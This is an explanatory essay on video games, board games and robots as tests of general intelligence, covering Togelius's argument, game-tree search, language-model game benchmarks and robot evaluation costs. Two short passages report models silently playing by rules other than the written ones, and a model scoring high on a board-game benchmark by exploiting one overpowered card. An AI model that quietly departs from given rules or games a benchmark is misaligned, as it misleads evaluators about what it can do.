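# Video games as a test of general intelligence, compared with board games and robots

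## What is the argument for video games?

Researchers develop and compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems on tasks that include video games, board games, robots, image recognition and theorem proving. Some researchers argue that video games are the best available test of general intelligence, because they require more skills than board games do and take far less time and money than robots. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, made this case in 2016 in two blog essays and a book chapter.

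### The basic terms

A testbed is a set of tasks used to develop or compare AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed procedure for scoring systems on a testbed, so that results from different laboratories can be compared. Super Mario Bros. becomes a testbed when researchers connect their software to it, and a benchmark once they also fix the levels, time limit and scoring.

An agent is an AI system that observes a situation, acts, and then observes the result. The environment is whatever it acts in, such as a game, a simulation or a physical room. An episode is one run of a task, from the start to the finish or the time limit, such as one attempt at a Mario level or one game of chess. Most work of this kind also assumes a reward, a number that tracks how well the agent is doing. In games, the score usually serves as the reward. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber,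 2011) lists this among the advantages of games, because a score that rises in small steps can distinguish a weak player from a slightly better one.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. It takes millions or billions of simulated plays, according to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, a summary of recent work by Togelius and colleagues. The speed of the environment therefore matters a great deal.

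General intelligence here means the ability to do well at, or learn, a wide range of different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Togelius and Yannakakis, in *General General Game AI*, have a shorter version: the capacity to solve multiple problems, not just one. There is also a mathematical definition, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 and which Togelius leans on. It scores an agent π as

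$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu(\pi)$$

Here E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that fully describes μ. Simpler environments get more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

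Nobody can compute this number, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Schaul and colleagues proposed estimating something similar by averaging the agent's results over a sample of games. The agent has a fixed amount of time for each game and chooses when to stop practising. Only the episodes after that point count, so early mistakes don't lower the score of an agent that learns by experiment.

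### Training on games and measuring with them

In the Mobile Dev Memo podcast episode *AI and video games (with Julian Togelius)*, Togelius describes part of his work as studying how to use games "to test AI or develop better AI", two purposes that are easily confused. The company General Intuition uses games to develop AI. *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation* (Takahashi, 2026) reported in September that investors put the $220M into training models with game data. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) uses games to test AI, ranking language-model agents against one another on a suite of ten board, card-style and social games.

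An argument for video games can hold for training an AI system and fail for measuring its intelligence, or the reverse. Speed saves the most time in training, because a robot that needs ten thousand attempts to learn a task might need only fifty to show how well it has learned it. Measuring can still take many episodes. If every model must play every other, 20 models make 190 pairings, and Lanctot needed a scheduler that skips settled comparisons to cut the number of episodes by about 62%. But a game that everyone can practise on for years is excellent for training and poor for measuring, since a high score may reflect only practice. The claim that games are the best *test* of general intelligence is about measuring, even though some of the reasons people give for it are about training.

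### Before 2016

Since the beginning of AI research, researchers have used games to test whether a machine can do something that seems to require thought. Alan Turing worked out a way to play chess, now known as minimax, in which the program picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent always replies as strongly as possible. He had no computer to run it on, so he did the calculations with pen and paper. Arthur Samuel later wrote a checkers program that improved by playing against itself, an early case of reinforcement learning.

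*Human-Level AI's Killer Application* (Laird and van Lent, 2001) makes a clear case for moving from board games to video games. John Laird and Michael van Lent, then at the University of Michigan, had spent most of the 1990s building simulated pilots for military training exercises. By 1997 they had fully autonomous simulated aircraft, but the military simulators required so much money and background knowledge that few other researchers could join in, whereas a commercial game cost $49.95. In the earlier conference version, Laird and van Lent (2000) set aside chess, checkers and Go because these "emphasize only a few human capabilities such as search and decision making", and they preferred games to robots because a researcher could work on thinking without a team of vision specialists. They answered the complaint that simulations are toys by pointing out that millions of people already played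 these games, so nobody had built them to suit a particular algorithm.

Laird and van Lent had already made most of the later argument, but with a somewhat different aim. They mainly wanted AI to control the characters inside games, such as enemies, partners and shopkeepers, and expected the game industry to need such characters soon. Togelius wanted AI to take the role of the human player.

### Togelius's argument

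*Why video games are essential for inventing artificial intelligence* (Togelius, January 2016) starts from the AI successes of the day. Neural networks had become very good at naming the objects in photographs and transcribing speech. Togelius calls these pattern recognition problems, in which a system turns a large input into a label or some other small output. People also make decisions, carry them out and adapt when circumstances change, and recognition is one part of a system that constantly works out what to do next. On this view, a complete AI has to take actions in some kind of environment, so a test of one has to let it act.

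This premise was more plausible in 2016 than it is now. AI systems have since learned to write software and prove theorems, largely by training on text, and few people would have called those tasks pattern recognition. Togelius and colleagues reply, according to NYU Tandon, that programming is itself a kind of game, with clear rules and immediate feedback from testing and debugging. That may be right, but it uses "game" in a much broader sense than video games like Super Mario Bros.

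If the system must act, the obvious choice is a robot, and Togelius began there. As a doctoral student, he planned to have robots learn by an imitation of evolution, in which the software keeps the controllers that do best, makes altered copies and tries again. Learning one simple task would take thousands of attempts, each perhaps a few minutes long. Even a thousand three-minute attempts would take fifty hours without breakdowns, and his robots usually broke down. Their behavior also changed as the batteries drained and the motors warmed up. A more complex skill would have needed a more complex robot, with more parts to fail, and a more elaborate place to train it. He concluded that robots are "expensive, complex and slow" and turned to games.

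Board games solve the problem of speed, because a computer can play through millions of moves per second, and they seem to require thought. Togelius objects that relatively simple programs already beat every human at chess without being intelligent in any general sense. He describes the classic games as "turn-based movements on a discrete grid of a few pieces", with exact rules and no element of chance.

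His example of what video games add is Super Mario Bros., in which the player runs and jumps through a side-on landscape of gaps, platforms and enemies. To jump over a gap with an enemy on the far side, the player has to see both, judge how far Mario will travel at his current speed, predict where the walking enemy will be when he lands, and press the button at the right moment. There may also be a higher route with more coins and a greater risk of falling, and the clock is running down. This takes perception, timing, coordination, prediction, planning and a trade-off between risk and reward within a couple of seconds, whereas in chess the pieces stay still while a player thinks. Other games add hidden information (the strategy game StarCraft), a story to follow (the role-playing game Skyrim) and very long-term planning (Civilization).

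Many video games also run much faster than real time. Schaul and colleagues mention a research version of Super Mario Bros. that ran a couple of hundred games per second, which would cut the fifty hours of robot trials to about five seconds. Togelius limits the claim to "many (though not all)" games. In *How Darwin plays StarCraft*, a post from November 2016, he calls StarCraft perhaps the hardest game for computers to play well and notes that the full game could not run much faster than real time. Video games as a class offer both speed and richness, but a single game may well have only one of them.

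### Why one game is not enough

Togelius then raises a problem with his own argument. He had helped run yearly competitions in which researchers entered programs for a single game, and the winners kept improving, often for reasons that had little to do with AI. In the car-racing contest, the early winners used neural networks evolved to keep the car on the track. Later programs drove better but were, if anything, less general, because they steered with hand-written rules and used learning only to memorise the shape of the track.

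His remedy comes from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which he simplifies to an agent's average performance on all possible problems. The actual formula uses weights because a plain average over infinitely many problems doesn't exist. Since nobody can test an agent on everything, the practical substitute is a large and varied set of games, preferably ones the agent's developers have never seen.

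In his July essay, *Which games are useful for testing artificial general intelligence?*, Togelius (2016) gives three criteria for a test. The games should be good, on the theory that much of the fun of playing comes from learning, so a game people enjoy keeps giving them something to learn. They should call on a broad range of skills. Most importantly, the test should include more than one game. He then compares the three multi-game frameworks that existed at the time.

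| Framework | Games | What the agent receives | New games for each test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Game Playing Competition (from 2005) | Turn-based, mostly similar to board games | The full rules | Yes |
| Arcade Learning Environment (2012) | Games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console | The screen image and the score | No |
| General Video Game AI Competition (from 2014) | Simple two-dimensional arcade and puzzle games | A tidy description of the current state, and a simulator for trying out moves | Yes |

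He judges that the third tests the broadest range of skills, but adds that readers should treat this judgment with caution because he helped create it. Caution is warranted, because agents in that framework did not have to interpret a screen, which is one of the skills that set video games apart from board games. Agents in the Atari framework did, but they played a fixed list of famous games that researchers could train them on for as long as they liked, so no framework of 2016 was the test he argued for.

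### What he conceded

Togelius grants that none of the three frameworks tested language, story comprehension or reasoning about emotions. He answers with "patience", predicting that future benchmarks will require these skills for a good score as researchers add role-playing, adventure and social games.

Togelius also makes a more serious concession. He is convinced that video games challenge all forms of intelligence "except perhaps those closely related to bodily movement". Schaul and colleagues had offered a partial answer five years earlier, arguing that an agent in a three-dimensional game world has a body of sorts and must relate its own movements to the space around it. However, such a body has no motors that wear out or batteries that drain. Games are cheaper than robots partly because they leave out the problems that made Togelius give up on robots, so they cannot test whether a system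 could cope with those problems.

Togelius (2016) describes the chapter version, *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, as "equal parts propaganda and science fiction". Its evidence is mostly one researcher's experience and examples of games that clearly require several skills. It does not measure how much cheaper games are than robots, or how many skills a given game requires.

Researchers still give much the same reasons. In *lmgame-Bench*, which introduces a benchmark of six video games, Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) write that playing such games takes perception, reasoning, memory and long-horizon planning. How well AI now plays unfamiliar games is disputed. Togelius and colleagues argued in 2026 that it still plays them poorly, while AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar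 interactive environments without instructions. The model got the higher score with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

The argument itself has five premises, from which Togelius concludes that video games, taken together, are the best testbed for general intelligence:

1. A test of intelligence must have the system act in an environment.
2. Robots meet that condition, but they are expensive, complex and slow.
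3. Board games are fast and cheap, but they exercise few skills.
4. Video games are fast and cheap as well, and they exercise many skills.
5. The test must use many games, preferably ones that the system's developers have not seen.

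## What do board games test, and what do they leave out?

The criticism that board games exercise few skills applies well to chess, checkers and Go, the games that AI researchers have studied most, but poorly to many others. The difference comes from features that these classical games share and that computers exploit.

### Why search works on chess and Go

Chess players take turns, and nothing on the board changes while one of them thinks. The state of the game, meaning everything that affects what can happen next, is small and discrete, since each piece on the board stands on exactly one square. Both players see the whole state and know the exact rules, so a program can work out which position follows from any move. This lets a programmer write a perfect and very fast simulator, in which the program can try moves and take them back before choosing one. Choosing a move by simulating many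 possible sequences of future moves is called tree search, because the sequences branch at every turn.

A tiny game shows how far this goes. Put four counters in a pile. Two players take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Minimax, the method that Turing worked through on paper for chess, values the positions backwards from the end. Write v(n) for the value of a pile of n counters to the player whose turn it is, with +1 for a certain win and −1 for a certain loss. Taking k counters hands the opponent a pile worth v(n − k), and whatever is good for the opponent is equally bad for the player who moved, so

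$$v(n) = \max_{k \in \{1,2\},\; k \le n} \bigl(-v(n-k)\bigr), \qquad v(0) = -1$$

An empty pile counts as a loss because the opponent has just taken the last counter. The rest follows one pile at a time.

| Counters left | What the player to move can do | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, the opponent has won | −1 |
| 1 | Take one and win | +1 |
| 2 | Take two and win | +1 |
| 3 | Leave two or leave one, and the opponent wins either way | −1 |
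| 4 | Take one and leave three, which loses for the opponent | +1 |

So the first player wins by taking one counter. The calculation involves no insight into the game and would work unchanged on any game with the same properties.

The table stops working when the game loses these properties. If a cloth covers the pile, the player no longer knows which row of the table applies. If a counter vanishes every second, the answer may be out of date by the time the player finds it. If nobody has explained the rules, the player has to experiment for a while before filling in the table.

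### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

A program could in principle play chess perfectly by searching every possible continuation, but there are far too many. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.5 million possible sequences of four moves (two by each side) and nearly three quadrillion of ten. Chess programs therefore search only to a limited depth and use a formula called an evaluation function to estimate how good each resulting position is. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second on purpose-built chips. Its evaluation function combined some 8,000 features of a position, and IBM's engineers tuned it with help from grandmasters.

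Go resisted this approach. It has around 250 moves per turn, and nobody could write a good evaluation function for it. Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers took up from 2006, avoids the need for one by playing games out to the end and counting who wins. The program repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the most promising moves through the part of the tree it has already built.
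2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds it.
3. From there it finishes the game with random moves.
4. It records the result at every position it passed through.

"Promising" has an exact meaning. In the standard version, the program picks the move a with the highest value of

$$\frac{W_a}{N_a} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_a}}$$

where N_a is how often it has tried the move, W_a is how many of those tries ended in a win, N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The left-hand term favors moves that have done well and the right-hand term favors moves it has hardly tried.

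In the four-counter game, random play already favours the better first move, which is to take one counter. The first player wins 75% of random games after taking one and 50% after taking two. As the tree grows, a larger share of the search's tries follow the opponent's best replies, and the two figures move towards their true values of 100% and 0%.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, replaced the random games with a neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses the probabilities to select which moves to examine, and uses the estimate instead of playing the game out at random. AlphaZero then trains on games against itself, adjusting the network so that its move probabilities match the search's choices and its estimates match the games' results. As the network improves, the search gets stronger and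 produces better examples for further training. In chess, AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. It then beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program at the time, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

Deep Blue bears out Togelius's point that a program can win at chess without general intelligence. AlphaZero is a harder case, because one method mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with no human games to copy, which is evidence that the method is general. But each game needed its own training run, and the network trained on chess could not play Go. DeepMind also supplied the rules and the simulator for each game. Neither program could have played the four-counter game without further work by its makers.

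But some of this narrowness comes from how researchers scored the games. Forty-four million practice games would take a person many lifetimes. The same board game would be a different test if only ten practice games were allowed.

### Games whose rules arrive on the day

The General Game Playing competition, one of the frameworks that Togelius compared in 2016, was an early attempt to fix this. Competing programs get the rules of an unfamiliar game only when the match begins, as logical statements in the Game Description Language. One of the statements for tic-tac-toe amounts to "if the same symbol is in all three rows of a column, that column is complete".

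This rules out an evaluation function tuned by grandmasters, but programs can still use tree search because they can turn the logical statements into a simulator automatically. Monte Carlo tree search works especially well because it doesn't require knowledge of what a good position looks like. CadiaPlayer, a program from Reykjavik University, won the competition with it in 2007, 2008 and 2012. The competition rewarded a more general program than Deep Blue, but much of that generality came from properties that all the games shared.

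A language model without such software has to do the simulating itself. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) measured how well four models do this on 35 games, including chess, checkers and simplified versions of Pac-Man and Bomberman. The models were given the rules and had to work out what follows from them, rather than play to win. An exact interpreter of the language checked every answer. The results below are the share of answers that were completely correct, averaged over all 35 games.

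| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the position after one move | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| List every legal move | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| Give the position after five moves | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Choose five legal moves and give the resulting position | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

The drop over five moves is roughly what small, accumulating errors would produce. A model that gets each step right 95.6% of the time, with independent errors, would get five in a row right about 80% of the time. That error rate would ruin a tree search, which may need millions of steps without a mistake.

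The models made some errors that no conventional program would make. In a trading game called *farmers*, whoever wrote the rules had apparently left two out, so players kept goods they should have lost. Gemini 2.5 Pro could point out the omission when asked, but during the test the models played by the sensible rules instead of the written ones, without saying so, and lost marks for it. This is a failure to simulate the game as described, though whether it is a failure of intelligence is debatable.

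Świechowski and colleagues also disguised the games by replacing words such as "cell" and "capture" with meaningless ones, to find out whether the models were reasoning from the rules or remembering familiar games. They call the resulting drop mild, which is fair for the two Gemini models but not for GPT-OSS. On the five-move task, Gemini Pro fell from 73% to between 52% and 64%, depending on the disguise, while GPT-OSS fell from 39% to 8% or less. GPT-OSS seems to have relied heavily on knowing what the words meant.

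In *battlebrushes*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right position after five moves only 30% of the time, while the smaller Flash model was right every time. The study attributes this partly to the game's complicated interactions. But Pro also scored exactly 30% on the measure that gives credit for partly correct positions, so its wrong answers must have earned no credit. That looks much more like the effect of misplaced brackets, which the study mentions elsewhere and which made an answer score zero even if the model had worked out the position correctly.

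### Language models at chess

Chess was among the harder games in this study. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct position after a single move 85% of the time, but produced a complete and correct list of legal moves for only 15% of positions. The 15% figure understates how close the lists were, because a single error makes a whole list wrong. A partial-credit measure divides the number of moves in both the model's list and the correct list by the number in either. A model that listed 18 of 20 legal moves plus two illegal ones would score 18/22, or 0.82. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.78.

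The vast amount of chess writing in the model's training data seems to have helped it less than one might expect. The model gave the right position after five moves 65% of the time with the normal names for the pieces and actions, and 55% of the time with those names disguised.

These models are now two generations old. The main public source of results on play itself is Game Arena, a platform where Google DeepMind and the data science site Kaggle have AI models play against each other. According to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, both released in late 2025, held the top places in Game Arena's chess ranking. They also led in poker and in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion. Google has since released Gemini 4, so that order is probably out of date too. The ranking also compares the models only with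 one another, so the best one at chess could be as strong as a grandmaster or only as strong as a decent club player.

A language model's chess score also depends on the tools it has. A current model that can write and run code could write a tree search and play far better than it can by reasoning in text, but the game would then be a test of programming. This ambiguity did not arise with Deep Blue, because IBM's engineers had done the programming.

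Google responded to the complaint about board games by adding other tabletop games alongside chess. Its *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* presents Werewolf as a step beyond "the transparent logic of chess", because players have to deal with incomplete information and tell truth from deception in conversation.

### New games on demand

Chess and the older General Game Playing games have been public for years, so they may be in models' training data. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem with gg-bench, a benchmark of games invented by a language model. OpenAI's o1 wrote 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games and then the code to run them, at a total cost of $1,162. Software discarded games that crashed, never ended or needed too much computing power. For each remaining game, the researchers used reinforcement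 learning to train an opponent through a million time steps of self-play. In matches, the opponent also ran a Monte Carlo tree search before each move, something like a small version of AlphaZero.

They also checked that the opponents were beatable. They saved each one at four stages of training, played these versions against each other, and kept a game only if one version beat another more than 80% of the time, which left 126 games. In each game, the language models then faced the losing version.

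Ordinary language models won between 7% and 10% of their matches. Reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, did much better. o3-mini won 31%, DeepSeek-R1 32.5% and o1 36%. All the models were given the rules and a list of legal moves, so most of the losses came from poor strategy and few from illegal moves. The comparison was uneven because the opponent had practised the game at length, while the language model was seeing it for the first time. All seven models came out by early 2025, so the results are very weak evidence about current ones.

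Games about combat made up 31.1% of the original thousand but only 9.4% of the final set, while number games rose from 20.3% to 36.7%. Verma and colleagues suggest that number games are easiest to program and that winning and losing are harder to define in combat games. Word games largely dropped out because they allow too many possible moves. The games that remained were new but mostly of a familiar kind, small, discrete and easy to simulate. In *Isolation*, for example, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. They may not claim a square next to one already claimed, and a player who cannot move loses. There are at most 8,192 patterns of claimed squares, so a computer could quickly value every one by working backwards from the end of the game, just as with the four counters.

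### Practice on an unfamiliar board game

Another way to make a board game demanding is to limit practice and test whether the player improves. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, did this in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, using the board game Earthborne Rangers, in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues missions. A model plays the first five days of the game's story ten times. Each playthrough has 21 objectives, which the model has to discover for itself. An experienced person takes two to four hours to complete a playthrough. The model is told that only the last two playthroughs count, so it can use the first eight to experiment.

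Epoch AI picked the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. The game also consists almost entirely of cards and text, so weak visual perception cannot explain a low score. The model receives the full rulebook. Its parameters stay fixed throughout, so it can retain what it learns only as text. A run produces more text than the model can process at once, so software condenses the text into a summary whenever it passes a set length. After that, the model has only the summary and any notes it saved.

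Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results on July 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

Much of the trouble came from a mechanism called fatigue. Before playing, the player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Creatures and obstacles that the player has failed to deal with remove extra cards, so the deck serves as health, time and resources at once. The published figures fit a simple formula, in which the deck loses one card per round anyway and f more to fatigue:

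$$\text{rounds per day} = \frac{24}{1 + f}$$

An expert keeps f at about 0.6 and gets 15 rounds, while random play gives an f of 3.5 and just over five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both averaged an f of 2.1, which gave them fewer than eight rounds, because they pursued objectives and neglected the threats around them. They still did this after thirty attempts.

The models also experimented very little. Decks can be coarsely grouped into 32 types, and the best might score twice as much as the worst. Most of the playthroughs were free for exploration, so a sensible player would try many types. Every model used a single type for at least half of its practice, and Opus 4.8 tried far fewer decks than its predecessor Opus 4.1. Even a written strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a later, more explicit guide helped more.

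Generality Labs, an auditing organisation that Epoch AI hired, praised the game as a test but thought the arrangements for notes and summaries held the models back. Agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes, so the auditors suggested forcing them to tidy up. Epoch AI declined because it considered keeping good notes part of the ability being tested. That is reasonable for finding out how a model would manage in an ordinary long job, but less so for finding out the most it can learn. When Epoch AI changed how much text could build up before the software condensed it, GPT-5.5's score moved by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives.

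Between mid-July and mid-August, Epoch AI also collected a human baseline under stated conditions. It recruited 15 people from its staff's personal and professional networks, paid them $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores, and gave them nearly the same text interface as the models. Thirteen finished, and the best reached all 21 objectives.

Scores then jumped when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The card let a player bypass most of the fatigue and travel problems. Earlier models had used it, but not to its full potential. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it wanted to measure broad learning, not whether a model can find one trick. The ban is understandable, but Astra arguably deserved some credit, since clever human players also spot cards that break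 the game, and the best human player had found this one.

A model can score high without learning, so Epoch AI began measuring learning separately. It takes a model's score after ten playthroughs and subtracts its score from a run of only two, where it has to do its best immediately. At the July audit, the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from practice in one of the experimental settings, and other leading models two or three. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. It is unclear how this fits with Opus 5.5's gain of five objectives, unless that gain came from a non-standard setting, such as the one in which several agents share the work.

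The comparison with humans may make the models look further behind than they are. People can't be made to forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI subtracted their scores on their own first two playthroughs. The players knew these playthroughs would not count, which may have lowered their early scores and made their improvement look larger. Either way, within about five months models went from showing no learning on a board game to learning almost as much as humans. They did so in ten playthroughs, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million.

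### Board or screen

Earthborne Rangers and chess are both board games, but they require different abilities. Conversely, a video game can turn into something like chess if the agent has a simulator. Super Mario Bros., Togelius's favorite example of a rich game, was largely a search problem for one program in a 2009 competition that he helped run. The program, entered by Robin Baumgarten, used a copy of the game's physics to simulate possible jumps and search for the best path, and it won without any learning.

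The properties of the game and of the set-up therefore predict more than the type of game does:

| Game and set-up | Waits for the player? | Everything visible? | Can the agent try moves and take them back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poker | Yes | No | Only by guessing the hidden cards |
| Earthborne Rangers in EBR-bench | Yes | No | No |
| Super Mario Bros. with a simulator | No | Only nearby | Yes |
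| Super Mario Bros. from the screen alone | No | Only nearby | No |

Tabletop games can test much of what Togelius wanted video games to test. Diplomacy tests negotiation, Hanabi tests cooperation through hints, and a long campaign game can test memory and learning. Their main gap is that they hardly test whether a system can make sense of a moving scene and act before it changes. The position in a tabletop game nearly always stays the same until a player moves, and the software versions that AI systems play usually present it as tidy text or symbols.

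## How much cheaper and faster are video games than robots?

Video games are thousands of times faster than robots for training a system by trial and error. The advantage is smaller for testing a finished system, which takes far fewer trials. It is smaller still when the player is a large language model, which usually takes longer to choose an action than the game takes to carry it out.

### Why robot trials are slow

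Togelius turned to games because robots were too slow and unreliable for the thousands of attempts that learning takes. NYU's *Teaching Computers To Be More Creative Than Humans* repeats this account. In lectures in the mid-2010s, Demis Hassabis, who designed video games before he co-founded DeepMind, argued that an AI has to learn by acting in a world, but that the world can be virtual. He favored games because they supply unlimited training data, let researchers run many tests in parallel and make progress easy to measure.

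A well-funded laboratory still faces most of the same obstacles. Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, describe how the Toyota Research Institute tests the software that controls its two-armed robots. Roboticists call such software a policy. A single trial goes like this:

1. A person sets out the objects. A screen shows the live camera picture laid over a picture of the intended starting scene, and the person moves things around until the two match.
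2. The robot attempts the task in real time. The person watches and stops it when it succeeds, does something dangerous or gets stuck.
3. The person answers yes-or-no questions about what happened, such as whether the robot grasped the apple.
4. The person restores the scene so that the next policy faces the same starting position.

Scenes are much harder to restore when they involve many objects, soft objects such as cloth, messy materials such as food and liquids, or actions that can't be undone. In one task the robot cores an apple, slices it, wipes the knife and puts it away. This can take three minutes, and the next attempt needs a new apple.

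People running robot trials also make mistakes, such as setting out the wrong object or leaving one out. In one study, a second group rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials, and their success figures differed from the originals by 2.3%. The simulated trials in the same study had a milder problem, in which the cloud system lost 104 recordings, or 0.2% of the total.

Test conditions for robots also drift. Lighting changes during the day, and the laboratory had to recalibrate its robots and cameras every week. During the project it also replaced the grippers and wrist cameras and retired two of its nine robot stations. To stop drift from favoring one policy, the evaluators ran every policy on one starting scene, in random order and without knowing which was which, before moving on to the next. Most games can restart from the same state in a fraction of a second, so they need none of these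 precautions.

All this makes errors expensive to correct. After the trials, the Toyota team discovered a bug that had scaled some of the training data wrongly. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so they estimated the bug's effect with a smaller experiment in simulation.

### The scale of robot studies

In 2016, Google researchers described robot arms that learned by trial and error to pick up objects from bins. Between 6 and 14 arms worked at a time, and they made more than 800,000 attempts over two months. Even if all 14 had run day and night, they would have gathered only 2.3 years of experience. Google's RT-1 model, from 2022, learned by copying people instead. Operators steered 13 robots through about 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months.

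Testing requires much less than this. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports that robotics researchers typically compare policies on only 20 to 30 real trials. Barreiros and colleagues ran 50 trials for each combination of task, policy and condition, for a total of 1,800 on seven robot stations. Even at three minutes per trial, including resets, that would take 90 hours of robot time. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026), a later study from the same institute by Lin, Arora and colleagues, used 2,835 real trials.

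Another approach is to spread robot evaluation over many laboratories. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and ran two anonymous policies back to back in the same scene, so conditions had to stay constant only for the few minutes each comparison took. They made 612 comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 trials.

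In *RoboColosseum*, the largest of these efforts, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hired up to 30 full-time operators for a fleet of more than 100 robots, arguing that projects that depend on students and volunteers are hard to sustain. Between September 17 and October 28, 2026, the project made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. That is about 136 comparisons a day, or about 270 trials if each comparison took two.

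| Study | Real trials | Robots and people |
|---|---|---|
| Barreiros and colleagues | 1,800 | Seven robot stations at one institute |
| Atreya and colleagues | 4,284 | Evaluators at seven universities |
| Lin and colleagues | 2,835 | One institute |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 5,699 comparisons | A fleet of over 100 robots, up to 30 full-time operators |

Nguyen and colleagues also found that robot tests have to be large partly because a policy's rank on one robot and set of tasks is a poor guide to its rank on another. When they ranked policies on several types of robot, each with its own tasks, the agreement between the rankings was only 0.24 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). A researcher who wants a general result therefore has to pay for several kinds of hardware. The software needed 400 to 500 comparisons to reach about 90% agreement with the full ranking when it picked the most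 informative pairs, and roughly 1,000 when it picked pairs evenly.

Robotics researchers are trying to make trials easier to run. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) standardised the robots, lighting, layout and resets for a set of real-world tests, and let other researchers test their policies on this setup over the internet. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) ran several low-cost arms side by side under light supervision, and the main remaining manual step was resetting the scene.

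*From Rollout to Reset* (2026) argues that projects such as RoboDojo and RoboArena increase the number of trials without making each one cheaper, because a person still takes part in every trial. In its own system, the robot plans how to reset the scene from whatever state the last attempt left it in. *AutoEval* (2025) had already tested policies around the clock with very little human work, and its results closely matched those of tests run by people. If such systems come to handle apples and spilled liquids as well as simple objects, human work will no longer be the main limit on testing, but the robot will still move in real time.

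### How fast games run

An Atari 2600 shows 60 frames per second. The Arcade Learning Environment, the Atari framework that Togelius discussed in 2016, can run games at around 6,000 frames per second on an ordinary processor, 100 times normal speed. DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent trained on about 38 days of play for each game. At 6,000 frames per second, running a game for that much play takes about nine hours, not counting the agent's own computation.

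Newer environments are far faster because they run on graphics processors, which can simulate thousands of copies of a game at once. Craftax, released in 2024, is a two-dimensional game of exploration and survival that borrows from Minecraft and the dungeon game NetHack. Its developers trained an agent for a billion steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor, which is more than 277,000 steps per second, including learning time. A person pressing one key per second would need almost 32 years to take as many steps.

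The most famous game-playing systems used even more experience. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, beat professional players in matches that DeepMind revealed in January 2019. Each of its agents played up to 200 years of game time in 14 days, roughly 5,000 times faster than real time. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in April 2019, had played for about 45,000 years over ten months. That is nearly 20,000 times as much experience as Google's 14 arms could have gathered.

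Most of this speed came from running many copies of the game at once. As Togelius had pointed out, a single game of StarCraft can't run much faster than real time. Running more copies requires only more computers, whereas adding a robot means buying or building it and finding more floor space and usually more staff. Games made this training possible within a year, but it was still expensive. An early version of OpenAI Five trained on 128,000 processor cores and 256 graphics processors, far beyond the budget of a university laboratory.

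### What the speed is worth in a test

Suppose one system succeeds at a task 50% of the time and another 60% of the time, and a researcher wants to find out which is better. Chance can easily hide a difference of ten points in a small test. The usual standard is to accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and to ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one (statisticians call this 80% power). The number of trials for each system is then approximately

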